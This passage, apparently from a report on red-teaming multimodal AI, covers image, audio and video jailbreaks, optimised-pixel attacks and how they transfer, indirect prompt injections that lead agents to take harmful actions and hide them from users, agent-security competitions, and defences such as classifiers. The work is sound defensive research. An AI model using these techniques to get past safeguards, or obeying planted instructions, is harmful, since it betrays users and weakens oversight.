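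*Beyond Visual Safety* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind for requests to generate forbidden images. Against GPT-5, two text-only attacks succeeded 1.80% and 3.60% of the time, while a new attack that paired text with images succeeded 98.18% of the time. The gap was smaller on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, where the text-only attacks succeeded 37% and 55% of the time and the new attack succeeded 95% of the time. Because the paper compares a new attack with two older ones, these results don't show how much of the difference came from using images. Generating a forbidden picture is also a different task from writing a forbidden answer, and a product may have separate safeguards for it.

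A fairer test keeps the typed request the same and changes only the picture. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) describes a set of 100 harmful typed requests, each paired with a harmless picture from the internet, for testing models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This design can show whether merely adding a picture makes a model more or less likely to refuse. A red team could test for a meaning that arises only from the combination by sending the message alone, the picture alone, the two together, and the message with an unrelated picture. If the model gives the forbidden answer only to the matching pair, it has probably failed to refuse a meaning that neither part has alone.

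### Pixel changes found by optimisation

In the remaining kind of image attack, the picture may show nothing relevant to the request. It could be a photograph of a garden in which a program has altered the pixels slightly until the model answers a question it would normally refuse. Let *x* be the numbers in the original picture, *t* the typed request and *h* a harmful answer. The program looks for a set of changes δ that makes

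P(*h* | *x* + δ, *t*)

as large as possible, while keeping every individual change below a small limit ε. If ε is small enough, a person won't notice the difference.

With access to the model's parameters, the program can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each number in the picture would make the harmful answer more likely. It makes many small changes in the directions that help, then recalculates. Each change may have almost no effect alone. But if changing each of the 150,528 numbers added 0.0001 to the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, and the effects simply added up, the total would be about 15, making the answer more than three million times as likely.

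Text is harder to search in this way because a program can't change a word gradually. There is no token one hundredth of the way from "cake" to "bread". The program can calculate a promising direction, but then it has to jump to a real token, which may undo the improvement. Pixel values also change in steps, since they are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the steps are small enough for the search to work.

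*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, attributes the weakness to the high dimension of visual input, meaning that a picture contains very many numbers an attacker can adjust. That is only part of the explanation, because text also offers a huge number of options. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens. The attacker's main advantage with pictures is being able to improve an attack gradually.

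Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared searching for text that breaks a model with searching for altered pictures that do so. The text-search methods of the time could not reliably break safety-trained models, but altered pictures easily broke models that accept images. Qi and colleagues also broke models with altered pictures in 2023. Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find harmful text inputs that the search methods had missed, so they did not conclude that the text models were safe. They suspected that better methods would eventually give attackers similar control through text, and a much stronger text search appeared the following month.

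### Whether altered pictures work on closed models

As with strings of text, an attacker can optimise an image on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) showed that an attacker may need only the image encoder, not the language model. This could make any product that uses a publicly available encoder easier to attack.

In the most thorough early test, image jailbreaks mostly failed to transfer between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, worked with more than 40 open-weight models. Every picture they optimised jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually for a wide range of requests, but had little or no effect on other models. Optimising one picture against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but none outside the group. Transfer didn't improve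 when two models had the same image encoder.

Schaeffer and colleagues could transfer jailbreak images only between very similar models. When the models differed only in some extra training data, an image raised the target's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images made to attack eight closely related models at once worked nearly as well on the target as images made for the target itself. Outsiders rarely have eight models so similar to a closed model, unless its developer publishes open-weight versions.

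Zhang and colleagues had more success in 2026. For each open-weight model in the table, they made the optimised pictures using that model's parameters. For the closed models, they started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used somewhat different types of pictures containing text for the open and closed models.

| Model | Pictures containing text | Optimised pictures |
|---|---|---|
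| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 24.6% | 84.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (open) | 27.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B (open) | 29.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.6 (closed) | 17.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 19.7% | 47.1% |

Optimised pictures therefore lost about half their effect on the closed models but still worked more than twice as often as FigStep. This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to, because Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one picture that would work for many requests, whereas these attacks could use a different picture for each request. The newer method also trains small programs to predict how a target will respond, apparently using the target's responses to other pictures. If so, an attacker would need to query the closed model many times first, which could attract the developer's attention.

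Some evidence suggests that the newer open-weight models share more weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rival attack, FORCE. They made the pictures on Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on the other two open-weight models. FORCE succeeded 66% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 75% on Gemma-3-12B, only about four percentage points below their own method. Both results come from the same team and the same automatic judge, so independent replication would be valuable.

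The averages again include some mild categories. On GPT-5.6, optimised pictures succeeded most often for privacy violations (61%), financial advice (60%) and legal opinions (56%). The most effective attack also varied by subject. For malicious software on InternVL3.5-8B, pictures containing text succeeded 42% of the time and optimised pictures only 10%. A red team that tried only optimised pictures, the more sophisticated attack, would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was to malicious software requests.

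A single "image safety" score in a system card is hard to interpret, because a model could do well on OpenAI's tests with combined text and images and still be vulnerable to altered pixels. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know whether the test pictures contained written requests, supplied a missing part of the typed message or had pixels optimised for the attack. The reader also needs to know whether the test included the filters around the model and whether the attackers could adjust a picture after a refusal.

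### How many combinations there are to test

Suppose a red team has 20 text techniques, such as role play, and 10 ways of altering an image, such as changing the lettering or layout. It also has five ways of dividing a request between the message and the picture. This gives 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 combinations, or 50,000 with ten wordings in each of five languages. Trying each of those on 72 requests, the number FAR.AI used for each domain, would take 3.6 million attempts.

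The team can replace the original 1,000 tests with 200 that include every possible pair of options. It numbers the options in each list from zero and tries every text technique with every image treatment. For each test, it adds the two numbers, divides the sum by five and uses the remainder to choose how to divide the request. The team would find any weakness that depends on two particular options, but it would miss four fifths of the exact combinations of three.

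Random testing has similar gaps. If ten of the 1,000 combinations work, 100 random tests have about a 35% chance of missing them all, and the team needs about 260 tests to reduce that to 5%. If only one works, 260 tests will miss it 74% of the time. These figures assume that a working combination succeeds every time, but real attacks sometimes fail. The gaps are larger in FAR.AI's set, which includes some combinations that turn text into images and has over 100 million in total, even though Timm and colleagues allowed at most one change of form in each.

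Developers have the same problem when they choose examples for refusal training. Each image treatment added to the list creates another 100 combinations with the existing techniques, and training on a few of them may not protect against the rest.

### Instructions planted in documents and on screens

In the attacks described so far, the attacker is the person uploading the picture. When an assistant reads files, web pages or a computer screen, the attacker can be someone else, and the harm may come from what the assistant does rather than what it writes.

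When an assistant operates a computer, software sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point. The software carries out the action and sends another screenshot. The user's calendar, the buttons of an online shop and an advertisement bought by a stranger all reach the model in the same screenshot. Documents have a further problem, because software may extract text that a person looking at the page would never notice.

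Refusal training gives little protection here, because a planted instruction doesn't have to involve anything forbidden. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message, disguised as marketing, contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking an email as read is an ordinary task that a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to block. The instruction is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it and may miss the deadline.

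The assistant therefore has to work out who is giving an instruction as well as what it means. Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes give more authority to the results from a tool, such as a search engine or email program, than to the user's message. An attacker who can put text into those results may have more influence than the user.

### The 2025 agent-security competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition to attack AI agents, models connected to tools that let them act. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded people for the number and speed of their successful attacks and for being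 the first to break a model.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, so no attack could cause real damage. In one, a medical clerk had access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to get someone else's information. In another, an agent had to keep insulin at $35 a vial, and the attacker had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more. Automatic judges ruled quickly, and participants could appeal to human experts at the British and American government institutes.

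More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario type the organisers tested. The table shows the average success rates for attacks by the user (direct) and for instructions planted in material the agent read (indirect).

| Result of the attack | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuing a forbidden objective | 7.0% | No figure |
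| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks worked nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often for prohibited actions. Part of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios. The percentages are per user session. The success rate per attempt was only about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts).

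Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten attempts broke them in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures measure how well an attacker with a collection of proven attacks would do, not someone starting from nothing.

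Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too. One template, with only the task changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. More reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

The competition is strong evidence that models are bad at ignoring instructions in material they read, but weaker evidence about screens, because the agents used text-based tools rather than screenshots.

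### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues reported on a successor that did include screens. In three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, for a prize pool of $40,000. This time all the attacks were prompt injections, and most had to make the agent take the harmful action and give the user no sign in its final reply that anything had gone wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

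The 41 scenarios consisted of 18 with tools, 15 with computer code and eight with screens. The organisers excluded four from a trial round, so the main results cover 37. In the screen scenarios, the attacker controlled part of a simple web page, such as an advertisement or sidebar. The page was for booking or approving something, and the model received it as a screenshot.

The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and again every model failed at least once. They succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5%. Even Opus failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time with tools, 3.13% with screens and 2.51% with code.

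Screens were the weakest point for some models, though not on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts with screens and 8.9% with tools, compared with 1.1% and 0.6% for Opus. A company choosing a model to operate a browser should therefore look at the results for screens rather than the overall score.

The requirement to hide the attack makes the models look safer than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also met the requirements for the reply. In the others, the user might have noticed something wrong, though perhaps not before the agent had sent the money or deleted the file. Fewer than a quarter of Opus's harmful actions also met them, so it took harmful actions several times as often as the 0.5% figure suggests.

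In other ways the test was harsher than ordinary use. Attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would often have to guess. The organisers also had the companies' filters switched off, and most models ran without extended reasoning, so the results don't measure how often complete products would fail. Most web pages don't contain an attack, so the 0.5% figure doesn't mean that one page in 200 will take control of an assistant.

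Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and an Anthropic model did best, which is a reason for some caution. But participants saw the models under random names, so it would have been hard for them to favor one company. Similar numbers of people attacked each model, and those numbers had no clear relationship with how often the attacks succeeded.

The researchers later tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 of these attacks that had originally broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none that had originally broken Qwen worked on Opus. A red team can therefore learn more from one attack that breaks a well-defended model than from many that break a weak one. One participant contributed 63 near-identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on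 nine models.

The same collection worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Success rates were only weakly related to models' science scores, and Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more.

### Defences for pictures

One defence is to extract the text from a picture and run it through the filters used for typed messages. This works well for forbidden requests written on a card, as long as the software can read the handwriting or unusual lettering. It doesn't help with the photograph of the lemon cake, and it won't detect altered pixels in a picture with no text. It may also flag harmless requests, because a screenshot of a news site or a chemistry lesson can contain alarming words that have nothing to do with what the user is asking.

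An image classifier can recognise pictures that are harmful in themselves, such as scenes of violence. It would correctly classify the lemon cake as a cake but miss the request. The classifier is also a neural network that takes pixels as input, so an attacker can look for pixel changes that fool both it and the model.

Zhang and colleagues report that their altered pictures still worked after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring. Many products already make such changes before the model receives a picture. The changes might disrupt finely tuned pixels, but a developer shouldn't count them as much of a defence without testing them.

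Of these input checks, only a joint check, in which one model judges the picture and message together, can detect a harmful meaning in the combination. The checking model has to interpret pictures about as well as the model it protects, which makes the check slower and more expensive. It may also miss the same things that the protected model misses.

Checking the bot's answer avoids some of these problems. If the bot writes out the sourdough recipe, the recipe is text whether the customer typed the request, photographed it or hid it in altered pixels. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the input, the model's reasoning and the output. An output check is less useful when the user wants a picture. When an assistant can act, the check has to happen before it does, because reviewing a purchase afterwards may be too late.

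Red teams should attack these defences as part of the system. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) tests GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Seed 2.0 this way, using two prompt-based defences and two external filters. An attack counts as successful only if the answer is harmful and gets past the filter. Testing the model alone would count some attacks as successful even though the finished product would have blocked them.

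### Limits on what an assistant may do

A developer can also limit the damage when planted instructions fool the model. An assistant that summarises web pages doesn't need permission to send emails. If it must do both, the software can prevent text on a web page from determining who receives an email or what it contains. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such defences, which restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted material from influencing its next action. They argue that better training alone won't be enough, because some attacks work across many scenarios and many companies' models.

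Such limits don't depend on recognising an attack, so they can work against new ones, but they also make the assistant less useful. An assistant can't read an invoice and pay it, for example, unless the contents of a document can affect a payment. The software could allow payments only to known suppliers, but then the user would have to approve each new one.

Permissions also can't stop every harmful action. The organisers of the 2026 competition chose harmful actions related to the agent's task. An assistant that manages someone's inbox has to be able to mark emails as read, so a list of permitted actions would not have stopped it from marking the email about the contract deadline as read. Asking the user to confirm each action might have prevented this, but few people would use an assistant that asked permission for every email, and those who did would probably soon approve the requests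 without reading them.

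## Testing speech, audio and video

A customer can phone the bakery and ask for its secret sourdough recipe in the same words that another customer types. The phone bot's design determines what the language model receives from the call.

In one design, called a cascade, a speech-recognition program transcribes the caller's words and passes the text to an ordinary language model. Trained refusals and text filters then work as they would on a typed request. But the transcript leaves out the caller's tone and most background sounds, and it may contain mistakes.

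In the other design, the model processes the sound directly. Software measures the strength of each pitch in each short slice of the recording, an audio encoder turns the measurements into vectors, and a connector places these beside the text tokens, much as with pictures. GLM-4-Voice, an open-weight model, instead turns every 0.08 seconds of sound into a token. Either way, there is no transcript unless the developer makes one separately.

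| Safeguard | What it can check in a cascade | What it can check when the model processes sound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Words | Words, tone and background sound |
| Text filter on the request | Words | Nothing, unless the developer adds a transcript |
| Audio classifier on the request | Tone and background sound, if it runs on the recording | The same |
| Text filter on the answer | Words of the answer | Words of the answer, if the system also produces text |

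Neither processing speech directly nor transcribing it first is always better for understanding it. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*. The model solved 72.7% of a set of reasoning puzzles when they were typed, 67.4% when a program transcribed the speech first and 59.9% when it processed the speech directly. On general-knowledge questions, transcribing first gave the worst result of the three, at 59.2% compared with 70.2% for direct speech.

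### Text jailbreaks read aloud

Attackers have had years to develop typed jailbreaks, and a text-to-speech program can read any of them aloud. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well these spoken jailbreaks work on five models that process sound directly. Four were open-weight (two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, the newer Qwen3-Omni, and InteractiveOmni), and the fifth was OpenAI's closed GPT-4o audio model.

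The researchers used 100 harmful requests and three attack programs. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, AutoDAN-Turbo generates and collects its own strategies, and ReNeLLM hides the request in another task, such as completing code. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied.

Plain requests scored 0.04 on average when typed and 0.05 when spoken, so the models could refuse in both forms. PAP raised the average to 0.82 typed and 0.70 spoken. Speech also lowered the averages for AutoDAN-Turbo, from 0.87 to 0.61, and ReNeLLM, from 0.71 to 0.45. On GPT-4o audio, PAP scored almost the same typed (0.75) and spoken (0.74).

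Attacks designed for speech did no better. Two that combined sound with typed text averaged 0.62 each. Two that used sound alone averaged 0.23 and 0.24. One altered recordings with methods from *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), and the other wrapped the request in a short story. The comparison somewhat favours PAP because PAP could write up to 25 prompts per request, while the sound-only attacks had ten altered recordings and three stories respectively.

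Some products, such as smart speakers, don't let an attacker type. To test this case, Chen and colleagues took prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and played them to the other four models. PAP prompts still averaged 0.71. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak by typing to one model and then read it aloud to another, although the 0.71 average covers only prompts that had already worked on Qwen3-Omni.

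### Whether closer alignment is the cause

In this research, "alignment" means how similar a model's internal representations of speech and text are, rather than how well its behaviour matches human values. Developers want this similarity because it lets a model apply what it learned from text to speech. Chen and colleagues argue that it also lets text jailbreaks work in speech, an effect they call the alignment curse.

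Their argument starts with the internal states that a set of prompts produces in the model, once when typed and once when spoken. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. If it is at most δ, then

|P(harmful answer, spoken) − P(harmful answer, typed)| ≤ √(δ/2)

With δ = 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. With δ = 2, the limit is 100 points, which any two probabilities satisfy. In a cascade, if the transcript reproduces the typed prompt exactly, δ is zero and the jailbreak works equally well spoken or typed.

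The inequality is sound, and it applies to refusals as well as jailbreaks. If a well-aligned model refuses a typed request, it should usually refuse the same request when spoken. Plain requests seemed to fit this pattern, with low estimated divergence and low scores in both text and speech.

Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence for two of the five models:

| Model and attack | Estimated divergence | Typed score | Spoken score |
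|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The attack with the lowest divergence lost the least, and InteractiveOmni, which had high divergence throughout, lost the most. But on Qwen2.5-Omni, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost almost the same amount (0.25 and 0.26), even though ReNeLLM's divergence was 15 times higher.

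The large drops also have other possible explanations. ReNeLLM relies on brackets, line breaks and other marks that a text-to-speech program may skip or read out as words, so the model may never have received the same prompt. InteractiveOmni may have misunderstood long recordings. Between 92% and 96% of its replies to the spoken attacks contained no refusal, yet they scored only 0.21 to 0.35, as one would expect if the model tried to comply but misunderstood the request.

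The divergence estimates in the table are rough and may be too low, because the researchers first compressed the internal states to 15 dimensions, which can hide differences.

Chen and colleagues claim only that close alignment is enough for jailbreaks to transfer, and say it needn't be the only cause. Their results are good evidence that many text jailbreaks work when spoken, but weak evidence that better alignment made the models more vulnerable. Showing that would require changing one model's alignment while keeping everything else the same.

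Hsu and colleagues found that speech and text looked similar in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, but the later layers still favoured different answers. They studied puzzles rather than harmful requests, but their result shows that similarity partway through a model doesn't guarantee the same reply.

### When refusals don't carry over to speech

An older worry is that speech is dangerous because models align it poorly with text. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, both typed and spoken. The best example of the problem was LLaMA-Omni, an open research model, which gave harmful answers to 9.6% of the typed requests and 58.9% of the spoken ones. Its internal states for harmful and harmless requests were clearly separate when the requests were typed but mixed together when they were spoken.

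Most models had no such gap. The average was 17% for typed requests and about 22% for spoken ones, and GLM-4-Voice had nearly equal rates (18.7% and 19.5%). Peng and colleagues attribute much of this to its sound tokens. But Qwen2-Audio, which has the same general kind of encoder as LLaMA-Omni, also had nearly equal rates (6.9% and 7.3%), so the kind of encoder alone doesn't explain why some models have a gap. Alignment between speech and text doesn't explain it either, at least as Hsu and colleagues measured it, because they found only weak alignment in Qwen2-Audio.

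Poor alignment can also make a model harder to fix. Developers can sometimes make a model more likely to refuse by adding a fixed vector to its internal state. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that vectors calculated from recordings failed to produce refusals, and uses vectors calculated from text instead.

A poorly aligned model may not recognise that a spoken request is harmful, so an attacker can make the request directly, without a jailbreak. A well-aligned model is likely to refuse a direct request, but an attacker can read out a jailbreak that works in text.

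The second situation seems more common in recent models. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and variants, including GPT-4o audio and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash. The models refused plain harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Jailbreaks reduced refusals in both forms, but more in text.

The one large exception was requests to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers and software passwords. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secrets in 24% of typed cases and 78% of clearly spoken ones. A red team that tested only whether refusals about weapons carry over to speech would have missed this difference.

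### Accents, emotion and noise

Spoken requests vary in accent as well as wording. Peng and colleagues had text-to-speech programs read their requests in American, British, Indian and Australian accents, and the average rate of harmful answers stayed between 22% and 25%. Some individual models showed larger effects. A British accent halved the rate for SALMONN, from 38.6% to 19.1%, while for Spirit LM each of the three non-American accents raised it from 27.2% to about 40%. Changing the language had a larger effect on average, often lowering the rate, possibly because the models had little training in other languages and understood the requests less well.

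In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) combined many such changes. They tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests, with up to 20 versions of each that differed in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. At least one version worked for 45.8% of requests on average, compared with 7.1% for a single plain recording. Changing the recording instead of the speaker, for example by adding noise or echo, worked for 22.3%.

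Part of the increase must come from making 20 attempts instead of one. A fairer comparison would play the unchanged recording 20 times, as Hughes and colleagues did with repeated text prompts. A fictional story, with no special voice, worked for 37.6% of requests and took about 12 seconds per request, compared with 75 seconds for the 20 voices.

The label "audio attack" can also mislead. AdvWave, the most successful audio attack in *JALMBench*, had an average success rate of 96.2%. It can alter a recording's waveform, but in this test it used GPT-4o to reword each request over 30 rounds, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of wording than of sound.

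### What a transcript leaves out

The right answer to a spoken request sometimes depends on more than the words. Wang and colleagues had a child's voice ask how to use a power drill to make holes in a wall. They told every model in advance that the speaker's voice and the background might matter. Even so, GPT-4o audio ignored the child's age in all such requests, and Gemini 3 Pro warned or refused because of it in only 39.5%. When the researchers gave three leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, the requests as text with a note that the speaker was a child, the highest rate of safe responses was 92.5%.

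Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.1% with slurred speakers who asked, for example, how to start a car, but 16.3% with angry speakers who asked about dangerous tools. These speakers aren't attackers, and some developers may not want a model to guess a speaker's age. A cascade, which gives the model a transcript of the speech, would have to answer from the words alone unless another component analyzed the voice.

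Background sound can also hide an attack. Wang and colleagues placed an unsafe instruction in the background of a harmless spoken request. For every model, at least 46.8% of the resulting unsafe replies involved instructions that the model had handled safely when given them alone. In a cascade, the outcome would depend partly on whether the speech-recognition program transcribed the second voice.

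### Telling a safety failure from a mishearing

If the bakery's bot refuses to reveal the sourdough recipe to someone typing but gives a long answer to a caller with a strong accent, it may have ignored its restriction, or it may have misheard "sourdough" and answered a different question.

A tester can type a harmful request, play it in a clear voice, and then change one feature at a time, such as the accent, while keeping the words, standing instructions, number of attempts and grader the same. To check whether the bot understood, the tester should also ask it to repeat what it heard and make harmless requests in the same voice. If the bot repeats the harmful request correctly and still gives the harmful information, it has failed to refuse. If it garbles harmless requests too, a low rate of harmful answers doesn't show that it is safe.

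For tone and background, Wang and colleagues asked each model direct questions, such as whether the speaker was a child. The leading models usually answered correctly. Together with the good results for written notes, this suggests that the main problem was failing to act on the sound rather than to detect it.

The researchers also transcribed every synthetic recording and discarded those with more than 5% of the words wrong. This removes many mishearings, but it discarded 6.8% of the Indian English recordings and 9.2% of the African English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the Chinese accents. Testers who filter this way should report what they discarded, because a product may work worst for those speakers. Using synthetic voices was less of a problem. In three of the tests that the researchers repeated with human speakers, models responded to the risk only slightly more often than they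 did with synthetic voices, by about two or three percentage points where the cue was emotion or a child in the background.

### Meaning spread over a video

Video has the same problems as pictures and sound, and it can also split a request across frames or between the picture and the soundtrack. A customer could show the bakery's bot a series of cards with one word of the recipe request on each, and a check of separate frames would miss it. Or the video could show the lemon cake while a voice asks, "How do I make this?" To catch that request, the bakery would have to check the picture and soundtrack together.

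Many systems also process only some of a video's frames. If a system takes eight evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, they are 15 seconds apart, and a card that appears for three seconds has a 20% chance of being in one of them. Taking one frame per second would always catch the card, but the system would have to process 15 times as many frames. If a filter and a model use different frames, the model may receive the card in a frame the filter never checked, so the filter should at least check every frame that the model receives.

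As with still pictures, a tester can try a video's soundtrack and frames separately and then together. To see whether a failure depends on timing, the tester can shift the soundtrack, reorder the frames or change how many frames the system takes in.

There is much less evidence about video than about pictures. Only four of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues catalogued specifically targeted video. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested models with first-person video, as if from a camera worn by the user, and a typed or spoken question. Most models showed a worse understanding of safety when the question was spoken, though Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was an exception and the drops were smaller for closed models. This comparison isolates the effect of speaking the question, but not the effect of the video.

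*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that strengthening a refusal signal taken from text made models safer with images and video, including in tests with video jailbreaks. Some of what a model learns about refusing text therefore seems to apply to video too. Without correction, the signal also made models refuse too many harmless inputs.

### Checking speech before anyone hears it

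The simplest defence is to transcribe the request or the answer and run a text filter on the transcript. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to check answers as text. It cut the rate of harmful answers to plain spoken requests from 21.5% to 0.4%, but the rate for persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) fell only from 90.4% to 82.1%.

An audio classifier works on the recording itself. Feng and colleagues compared one, VoiceShield, with written instructions telling the model to be careful:

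| Result across ten open models | No defence | VoiceShield | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that worked | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Fictional stories that worked | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Requests that worked in at least one of 20 voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield gave almost no protection against an attacker who kept changing voices. The written instructions worked much better, but they led to refusals of nearly half of harmless requests, which would soon drive users away from a voice assistant.

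*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines both kinds of check, using one program to detect voices and sounds and another to check a transcript. The system can block a combination, such as a public figure's voice reading false news, when neither part alone would be enough to block it. It was right 87.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 used as the judge.

Most of that advantage came from Kang and colleagues' own tests, which used the same risk categories as their system. On their main speech test, the system scored 83.2% and Gemini 3 scored 35.7%, but on an outside test from Nvidia the scores were 91.3% and 90.0%. For their own tests, they also kept only the unsafe recordings that an ordinary transcript filter had missed, so the results can't show how often a transcript would have been enough.

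All these checks are harder to use in live conversation because a caller expects a quick reply. VoiceShield took about 0.14 seconds per recording and *AudioGuard* took 1.4 seconds. Checking a complete answer takes longer because the model has to finish it first. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, this took 5.4 seconds on average for requests that every model answered.

A product could instead check the first sentence, start speaking, and check each later sentence while the previous one plays. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word sentence lasts six seconds, which is long enough for any of these checks. But the check may not detect a harmful answer until several sentences in, when the caller has already heard part of it. Holding back the whole answer until it has been checked is safer for subjects such as weapons, where a few seconds of silence matter less.

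Speech also affects what a safe answer can contain. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) notes that a written reply to someone in distress can express sympathy, name the danger and tell the person what to do, while a spoken reply may have to leave something out because a listener can't skim. Testers should therefore judge the product's spoken reply rather than assume it matches the written one.

Feng and colleagues did not test commercial products or live calls. The closed models in the other jailbreak tests received prepared recordings, so those tests don't show how a finished voice assistant would respond to an attacker who interrupts, changes tone and tries again during a call.

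## Testing the filters around the model

Even if a caller gets the bakery's bot to answer with the sourdough recipe, a separate safety classifier can block the answer before the caller hears it. Red teams therefore have to attack the model and the classifiers both separately and together.

### Where classifiers sit and how they learn

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It can stop an obvious attack early, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, so it can detect harmful instructions directly, but it may miss a reply that makes sense only alongside the request. An exchange classifier reads both the request and the answer. A probe reads activations that the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. Each produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which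 the system blocks.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The researchers start with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed topics include school chemistry and common medicines, and the blocked ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The training then has four steps:

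1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and rephrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks.
3. The researchers add a large collection of ordinary, harmless material.
4. They fine-tune language models on the labelled examples to distinguish harmful from harmless text.

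The list of allowed topics matters as much as the list of blocked ones. If a bakery trained a classifier only on requests for its secret recipe, the classifier might learn to block every mention of flour. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training examples without waiting for real attacks.

The input classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, such as having a remark about the weather stand for a recipe. This is a practical answer to the problem that Glukhov and colleagues raised. The output classifier has to work while the answer is appearing on the user's screen. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold, though the user may already have read the beginning.

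### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful report and paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, though the estimate relies partly on participants' own reports.

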